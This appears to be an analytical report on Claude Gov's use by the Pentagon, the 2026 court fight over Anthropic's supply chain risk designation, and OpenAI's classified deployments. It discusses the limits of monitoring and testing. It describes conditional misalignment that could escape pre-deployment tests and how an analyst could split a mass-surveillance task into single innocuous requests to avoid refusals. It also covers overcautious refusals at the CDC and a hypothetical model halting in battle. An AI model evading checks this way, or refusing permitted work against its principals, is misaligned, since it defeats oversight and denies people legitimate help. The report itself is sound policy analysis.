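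The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Anthropic announced the models about three months later, on 5 June 2025. By then, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had deployed them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top secret environments.

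In July 2025, Anthropic announced a two-year prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The two sides planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, work out how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations. Anthropic did not say who would do the fine-tuning or whether each prototype would get its own safety tests. It said that Palantir had built Claude into work on classified networks and that Claude Gov ran on Amazon Web Services infrastructure.

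A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a deal covering all three branches of government. The court's order calls the product in that deal Claude Gov too. But Anthropic had said in June that only people working in classified environments could use Claude Gov, so the deal may have covered a different version under a similar name.

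### What Anthropic changed and who tested it

Anthropic said Claude Gov understood intelligence and defence documents better than ordinary Claude models, handled more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and was better at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also said the model would "refuse less" when working with classified information.

In a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that it had trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. The difference is therefore at least partly in the model's parameters. An agency that receives Claude Gov gets a different model, unlike OpenAI's Daybreak customers.

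A problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows why agencies want a model trained for government use. The CDC was using a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe the prompts, but staff at a public health agency have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model trained for the public may refuse such questions because they look suspicious. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

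Training a model to refuse classified material less often might also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests that merely look official. The model can recognise a classified document only by its markings and contents, and it cannot check who is asking or why. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov contains no measurements of this effect.

The announcement says that Claude Gov underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as all other Claude models. It doesn't name the tests, give any results or mention a system card. It also doesn't identify the public model from which Anthropic developed Claude Gov, so readers can't look up that model's card and ask what changed. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic tested Claude Gov directly rather than relying only on the public model's results. That is good practice, but two problems remain.

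Some standard tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model built to refuse less may do worse on them, and Anthropic has to decide how much worse is acceptable. It did not state its decision in the announcement. Given Dubiński and colleagues' findings on conditional misalignment, Claude Gov also needs testing with prompts that look like classified files. A test designed for the public model is unlikely to contain many of those.

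The Pentagon's testing partly fills this gap. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for use, it and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations. According to the court, they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise this work and only responds to feedback and requests.

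These tests are probably closer to real use than anything Anthropic could design. But the order includes no scores and no indication of whether the testers also checked for deception or for help with biological weapons. A model could summarise intelligence reports as well as a human analyst and still be deceptive or help with biological weapons.

### What Anthropic could see and do after delivery

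In March 2026, the Pentagon justified its designation of Anthropic largely by claiming that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this could not happen. It wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to a model already running in a national security system.

According to the order, Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot view military users' prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The model is also static, meaning that it does not learn from use or change by itself. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the appeals court it had no "kill switch".

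To make even a small correction to a model the Pentagon uses, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test the replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it.

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It could not have switched off Claude Gov on the Pentagon's networks, even if it had found the model dangerous.

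Most of these facts come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. The company had an interest in showing that it could not sabotage anything. "Undisputed" in a court order means that the other side did not contest a point, which is weaker evidence than a technical inspection. But the government and its contractors run these systems, and the government had a strong reason to contradict him if it could.

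The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration discussed only the risk in new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The Pentagon had also started an audit for malicious or accidental intrusions into its Anthropic software, and did not claim to have found any. This makes Ramasamy's account hard to doubt, at least as it applies to the Pentagon. The evidence does not cover intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, which may have other arrangements.

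The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version. The court answered that the Pentagon tests every version and chooses when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That was enough legally, but the worry is technically more reasonable than the order suggests, because conditional misalignment could escape those tests too. It applies to every supplier, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

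Secrecy alone does not explain why Anthropic could see nothing. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top secret work, so some of its employees could lawfully have read classified logs if the Pentagon had shared them. The Pentagon could have let a few of them examine a sample of prompts and answers on its own premises, without giving anyone at Anthropic the power to change or stop the model. An army has good reason not to let a supplier shut off a model it uses, but the case against letting the supplier's cleared staff look for faults is weaker, although each additional reader is another possible source of leaks.

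### Limits in the model and limits in the contract

The court describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude, some of which also exist on Claude Gov.

The first is training, which stays with the model after delivery.

The second is a set of safeguards that monitor the commercial model in real time and sometimes intervene. These safeguards are much more limited on Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but it cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

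The third layer is the usage policy. The Pentagon's version included a government addendum and allowed more than the commercial one. By January 2026, it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions Anthropic later refused to give up. These limits existed only in the contract, and the court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

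If an analyst gave Claude Gov the private messages of 5,000 Americans and asked it to rank the writers by hostility to the government, the model might refuse because of its training. If it complied, the monitoring tool might record a high score, but Anthropic would never see it. The contract forbids this work, but Anthropic would learn of it only if someone told the company.

The analyst could also send the messages one at a time and ask for a summary of each. Each request would then look like part of an ordinary investigation, so even a model trained to refuse mass surveillance would have trouble recognising it. The order does not say whether Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse either of the two prohibited uses.

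The contract was also indirect. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the usage policy, so if the Pentagon had broken it, Anthropic would probably have had to complain to one of those companies first. A company that earns far more from the Pentagon than from Anthropic would be reluctant to pursue the complaint.

In its brief, Anthropic says it has never tried to use the policy to control a customer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. His statement was a sensible answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon followed the policy. If the military had ignored the restrictions, Amodei would also have known of no operation they had obstructed.

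Training is the only way Anthropic can still influence what Claude Gov does on a military network, which may be why the Pentagon's complaint came to focus on it. In a court filing, the government said Anthropic might secretly change the model's behaviour in advance to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". A developer that trains refusals into a military model without telling anyone invites this suspicion. Publishing those refusals, or at least disclosing them to the customer, would largely address it and give the Pentagon's testers something to check.

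### What Anthropic learned about a military operation

Press reports linked Claude to the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California may discuss the same episode, but it refers only to the "Operation Incident" and does not name the country. The order therefore does not establish whether US forces used Claude in Venezuela, or for what purpose.

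According to Michael's declaration of 17 March, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of using the company's technology during an operation. The executive raised this with a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for operations. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use was wrong or illegal, or meant something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Amodei later told the Pentagon, before the government acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation.

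The order contains no account of how the executive knew about the operation. The executive cannot have learned of it from prompts or logs, because Anthropic had neither. A partner may have mentioned it, or the executive may have read a news story and asked. Either way, Anthropic depended on conversation for information it would normally get from its own monitoring.

In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael also wrote that Anthropic's "hostile posture" had become worse when its leaders questioned a use that the contract clearly allowed. A supplier that raises doubts during active operations is a real concern for the Pentagon, because commanders need to know that their tools will still be available the next day. But a supplier that cannot see how its model is used can investigate a possible breach only by asking, and after this episode other suppliers may prefer not to ask.

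Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies that it wanted an approval role in military decisions, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond the usage policy. Anthropic would have learned about an operation beforehand from such a call, but only if the Pentagon chose to make it. Calling would also have been unworkable if the exception concerned an incoming missile, for example.

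### The seven safety steps

The table applies to Claude Gov as the Pentagon used it until early 2026.

| Safety step | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | Applied by Anthropic, by its own account; further tests handed to the government | Anthropic's announcement gives no results, and the order gives none from the Pentagon's tests |
| Trained refusals | Applied, with fewer refusals for classified material | The size of the reduction is unknown |
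| Classifiers | Blocking apparently not applied | A tool scores prompts but cannot stop them |
| Monitoring of use | Impossible for Anthropic; handed to the government | It is unknown whether anyone reads the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Applied in the contract; technical enforcement impossible | Anthropic depends on the customer or a partner to report a breach |
| Response to incidents | Handed to the government | Anthropic can train a replacement but cannot install it or switch the old model off |
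| Published reports and outside tests | Publication unknown; outside testing handed to the government | The announcement refers to no system card |

"Impossible" describes the arrangement that Anthropic and the Pentagon had. Cleared employees with permission to read logs could have done some of the monitoring.

The lack of blocking is easier to defend for deliberate misuse than for misalignment, which vetting users does not address. Anthropic's October 2024 plan allowed looser safeguards for vetted partners, though the order does not mention whether Anthropic did such vetting for the Pentagon. Users with security clearances have already passed much stricter checks than most business customers, and a classifier that blocks an urgent question about a chemical weapon could itself do harm.

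The government is left to review the tool's risk scores, which offer protection only if an official reads them, can look up the prompt behind each one and has the authority to act. The order does not name such an official or specify how long the scores are kept.

Incident response has a similar weakness. The court noted that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Officials called Claude the best model available, so the praise was probably sincere. But Anthropic recorded dozens of incidents when its own staff used early versions of Mythos Preview, so Claude Gov is unlikely to have worked for a year without a fault worth reporting.

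Users are also more likely to report refusals than other faults. Officials will complain when a refusal stops them from finishing a job, as happened at the CDC, but they may not notice a fluent wrong answer or help that the model should have withheld. A developer that hears mostly about refusals will tend to make the next version refuse even less. The exchange of performance data and feedback that the two sides planned in July 2025 could have corrected for this imbalance if the Pentagon had shared the bad answers as well as its general impressions.

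## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over one contract term. In autumn 2025 they were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

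### From a contract term to a ban

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his Pentagon staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Amodei of Anthropic and Michael of the Pentagon had been emailing about the two prohibitions since early December. On 15 January, Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

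Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling Claude a danger to the military in one case and essential to it in the other.

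Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to impose this wider boycott.

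The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael finished on 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

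The Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator were among the other agencies that stopped doing business with Anthropic within days, without waiting for the courts to rule. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

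### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that foreign enemies could tamper with equipment in a global supply chain. The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing, and the Yale Journal on Regulation describes it as rarely used. The two laws define a supply chain risk in slightly different words.

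| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
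| First ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts. She reasoned that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had given no reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

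Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to Congress discussed none. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

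The D.C. Circuit (2026) had meanwhile refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

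The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. In April, the D.C. Circuit judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei's essay. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

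Each court's explanation fits part of what happened. The Pentagon had demanded the term from Anthropic months before the public quarrel and required it of every supplier, so Anthropic would probably have lost its contract for refusing it even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist. The dispute over the term does not explain the ban on Claude at the housing finance regulator, or the boycott Hegseth announced the day after Amodei's statement, when he accused the company of "arrogance". The evidence of retaliation is stronger for those measures than for the narrower decision to stop using Claude in Pentagon work.

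The majority also considered the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and had let the company contest both. Anthropic says in its brief that it received the formal determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Why training counted as manipulation

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. The D.C. Circuit's decision depended instead on how Anthropic trains the model before delivery.

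Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must involve a bad motive because "sabotage" and "maliciously" show what kind of conduct Congress meant. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that "manipulate" need not imply bad intent, and that training Claude not to perform certain tasks manipulates its design and operation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the other law.

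MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

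Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the specific items before it, so "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, a contractor that openly defends a lawful restriction would have to give in or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that builds safety limits into its product and says so.

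Henderson has the better argument about the definition of "manipulate". The word can be neutral, as when a scientist manipulates a variable. But if it means "arrange, operate, or control" in the statute, every supplier manipulates everything it makes, and Congress had little reason to list sabotage separately.

The majority can answer that even when the definition is met, the Secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But in this case the court made those requirements fairly easy to meet. It accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be slow, expensive and uncertain.

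The evidence for the worry is weaker than Katsas's wording suggests. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and did not involve Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. But the Pentagon decides whether to install any new version of Claude Gov.

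At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" and Katsas called it unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

### The argument for leaving it to the government

Suppose 40 drones attack a warship, too many for the crew to approve each shot. The software that ranks the targets uses a model that its developer trained not to take part in killing without human approval. The model stops, or it misclassifies the situation as one in which the crew has left the decision to the machine. There is no time to renegotiate a contract in the next 30 seconds. Even a rare failure of this kind matters, because commanders have to plan around it and may lose the ship if they don't know about it.

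The Pentagon also has a strong argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. A company that builds transport aircraft does not choose their missions. If every AI supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, military plans would depend on the private policies of several companies, any of which might change them. This would be a problem even if Anthropic were honest and well-meaning. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product creates operational uncertainty.

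These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and nobody in the dispute denied its right to do so. Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers. Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

These reasons are weaker support for a designation that also restricts contractors. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. A contractor could build Claude into a larger system without the Pentagon learning of Claude's limits. But Lin pointed out that Michael did not mention this concern in his memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

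The claim that a refusal in battle would be dangerous also needs evidence. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported in April that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. If so, refusing only those uses would never affect an operation. The remaining danger is that Claude might refuse a permitted task because it resembles a forbidden one.

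The Pentagon's testers could measure how often a model wrongly refuses before installing it. If Claude completed 3,000 simulated engagements without a wrongful refusal, for example, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. This assumes that the simulations are independent and resemble real combat, which is difficult to arrange.

The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the negotiations had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which repeats a CNBC report. This suggests that refusals were not seriously obstructing the work, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon's fear was false, since replacing a familiar tool during a war might have been more dangerous than keeping it.

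The argument about elected officials is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. The government's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. If the work is classified, the people under surveillance may never find out, which would leave them unable to challenge it in court or vote against the officials responsible.

### The argument for keeping the two limits

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be too grave to accept. The company knows how its models behave in unusual situations, and later incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview support its caution.

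Anthropic argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Officials may lawfully read a person's public posts and buy some commercial data about them. In the past, a shortage of analysts limited how many people the government could study this way. A model could combine the same information into a file on each of 100 million people without taking any single step that lawmakers had thought to forbid. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

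Doubts about reliability are a good reason to delay and test, but they do not justify a permanent ban. Models improve, and they should be compared with the soldiers and simpler software that would otherwise do the job. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails and the Pentagon knows more about the consequences of failure in battle, so neither can set an acceptable error rate well without the other. The two sides might therefore have agreed on a test that Claude had to pass before the prohibition ended.

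The gap in surveillance law is real, and closing it is Congress's job. A contract with one supplier is a poor substitute for a law because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier, as it did when OpenAI announced a deal on the day of Trump's order. Anthropic also couldn't see whether the Pentagon was obeying the contract. The prohibition would mostly have kept Anthropic from knowingly taking part in the surveillance, which is a legitimate aim for a company but gives the public little protection.

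Both limits also have unclear boundaries. The parties would have to agree on how many Americans can be monitored before surveillance counts as "mass" and how much human control keeps a weapon from being autonomous. If Anthropic decided these questions, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto would be partly right, but if the Pentagon decided them, the limits would not restrict it much.

Michael has since described the dispute more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and that a company with such terms cannot serve a supply chain full of weapons makers. He may have meant Anthropic's general usage policy, which restricts weapons development. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except the two. A supplier that rejects all weapons work would be much less useful to the Pentagon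 than one with only those two restrictions.

### What the ruling means for safety training

The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat safety limits trained into a government model as a supply chain risk, even if the developer acted in good faith and disclosed them. Publishing a list of trained refusals would therefore not protect a developer legally. The court did not make it illegal to train such limits into a government model.

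National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" its product. This may overstate the practical danger, because the majority was dealing with a developer that had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential and could enforce its position through training. A supplier without such a dispute is a much less likely target, but it now has a strong reason to avoid getting into one with the Pentagon.

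The ruling makes it legally risky for a developer to train a model to refuse requests if the customer objects to the refusals, but on a classified network those refusals are the developer's main remaining protection. Putting the same limits in the contract would not remove the risk, because Anthropic's two prohibitions were already in its contract and the court worried that the company would enforce them through training.

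A developer might instead let the customer switch off certain refusals. That would address the fear that a model will stop in battle, but it would leave the developer with no technical protection against misuse by the customer.

Cautious developers may also remove more than anyone has asked for, because they cannot predict which refusal an official will dislike. The Pentagon has good reason to want a model that does not deceive its operators or exceed its orders, and training a model to behave that way is "manipulation" in the same neutral sense. Some of OpenAI's experiments suggested that leaving out refusal training might also make a model more vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

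It would help if the developer and the agency agreed in writing on which refusals to train, how often the model may wrongly refuse a permitted task, and who must approve a change. The Pentagon's testers could then check the delivered model against the agreement. Nothing in the accounts of the ruling prevents such an agreement, but the ruling gives the Pentagon less reason to negotiate one.

### Removal and appeals at the end of 2026

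The Pentagon missed its deadline of 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was about to move the last of its classified AI work to other suppliers. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean summary by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The move took longer than planned because Claude was part of many systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data platform that used Claude to sort and analyse information.

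In the November interview, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer does not rule out other uses, such as defensive cybersecurity with Mythos, which Michael had treated as a separate matter in May. There is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon has removed Claude from its operational systems, but it is unclear whether it has stopped using every Anthropic model.

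Contractors must still keep Claude out of work they do for the Pentagon. National Law Review points out that the scope of this requirement is uncertain, for example whether it covers a personnel or accounting tool that only indirectly supports a contract. Some companies may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid signing a false certificate, which would partly restore the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

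On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a reading of "manipulate" that could apply to any company that trains a model. The government's filing is the latest reported step, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

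In California, Lin's ruling led to a permanent injunction against the broader measures, and a National Law Review article written after the September decision reported no further action there. The government had appealed her earlier, temporary injunction in April, but the appeals court paused that case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. Lin's ruling does not lift the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court reverses the September decision or the Pentagon withdraws the designation.

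## OpenAI and the other suppliers of classified AI

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. By then it had been selling to the US government for more than a year, and had kept much more control over its models with some customers than with others.

### ChatGPT Gov and the first Pentagon contract

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (28 January 2025) offered agencies a version of ChatGPT that they could run in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. GovCIO Media & Research's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency with ChatGPT Gov* describes the product as a container of code that agencies license and install themselves. The container appears to hold the chat software, while the model, at first GPT-4o, comes from the Azure service. An agency could therefore manage its own accounts and records without holding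 the model's weights. OpenAI's usage policies still applied, but the agency saved its conversations in its own workspace, so OpenAI probably had little chance to look for violations.

In June, OpenAI (2025) grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government and offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". It also announced a pilot contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples were healthcare for military families, data on purchasing, and cyber defence, but the Pentagon described the same contract as covering "warfighting and enterprise domains", in a notice quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI awarded $200 million US defense contract*. OpenAI said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, a condition that does not appear in the clauses it published in 2026 for classified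 work.

A month later, the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The Pentagon wanted the companies to build agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for combat and intelligence as well as office work.

### The model at Los Alamos

OpenAI gave up much more control at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer.

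Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model. The supercomputer, Venado, has no connection to the wider internet. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

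Los Alamos therefore almost certainly holds the weights on its own machine. The laboratory says that o3 runs on Venado's processors, and a computer cannot run a model without the weights in its memory. The laboratory's announcement does not mention weights, however, and only one news article reports the briefcases.

It is less clear what the laboratory may do with the files. OpenAI might have encrypted them or forbidden retraining by contract. Vox calls the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests "training data" for AI but does not make clear whether anyone trains o3 itself on them. If so, the retrained model would need new tests.

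OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear work, and advice from researchers with security clearances. It can review projects on a computer cut off from outside networks if scientists submit them first. OpenAI could approve a study of how plutonium ages, for example, but it would not know what the scientists typed afterwards unless the laboratory showed it the logs.

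The work also seems to have become broader than OpenAI's first description of it, which was reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear material. Vox reports that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so scientists could use it for weapons research, including simulations of how a warhead behaves under stress. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, talked about designing explosives that are safer to drop and components that are cheaper to make. Some of this is arguably nuclear safety, and OpenAI may have approved all of it.

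Theft is probably a smaller danger at Los Alamos than at most companies, because the laboratory has guarded nuclear secrets for 80 years. A faulty model would be harder to deal with, because OpenAI would have to persuade the laboratory to stop using it. Gary Grider, who runs the supercomputers, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published a month before the delivery, lists handing over weights among the changes that can reopen a safety review. It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out a new review for Los Alamos. The deployment also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's later statement, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that it had not rushed into a contract for classified deployment, because its safeguards were not ready. Los Alamos had by then been running o3 on a classified network for about six months, though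 OpenAI may have meant only Pentagon contracts.

### The clauses OpenAI has published

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their classified agreement on 27 February 2026. OpenAI published parts of it the next day and added new surveillance language on 2 March. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) treats the agreement as a revision of the June 2025 contract and cites an Axios report that the two sides had not formally signed the new version as of 3 March.

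The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those protocols could limit what the Pentagon does, but the clause does not identify them or name anyone to interpret them. OpenAI had already accepted similar wording for unclassified work. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), posted on 9 February, described the company's safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses".

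OpenAI also announced three red lines, uses it will not allow. They are stricter than the contract language that is supposed to enforce them.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract language | What the language leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased data | Data on Americans collected while watching foreigners, and the meaning of "surveillance" |
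| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Important decisions for which no rule requires approval |

If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for a certain class of defensive drone, and no law or regulation required it either, the contract as published would let an OpenAI model direct those drones, but the red line would still forbid it.

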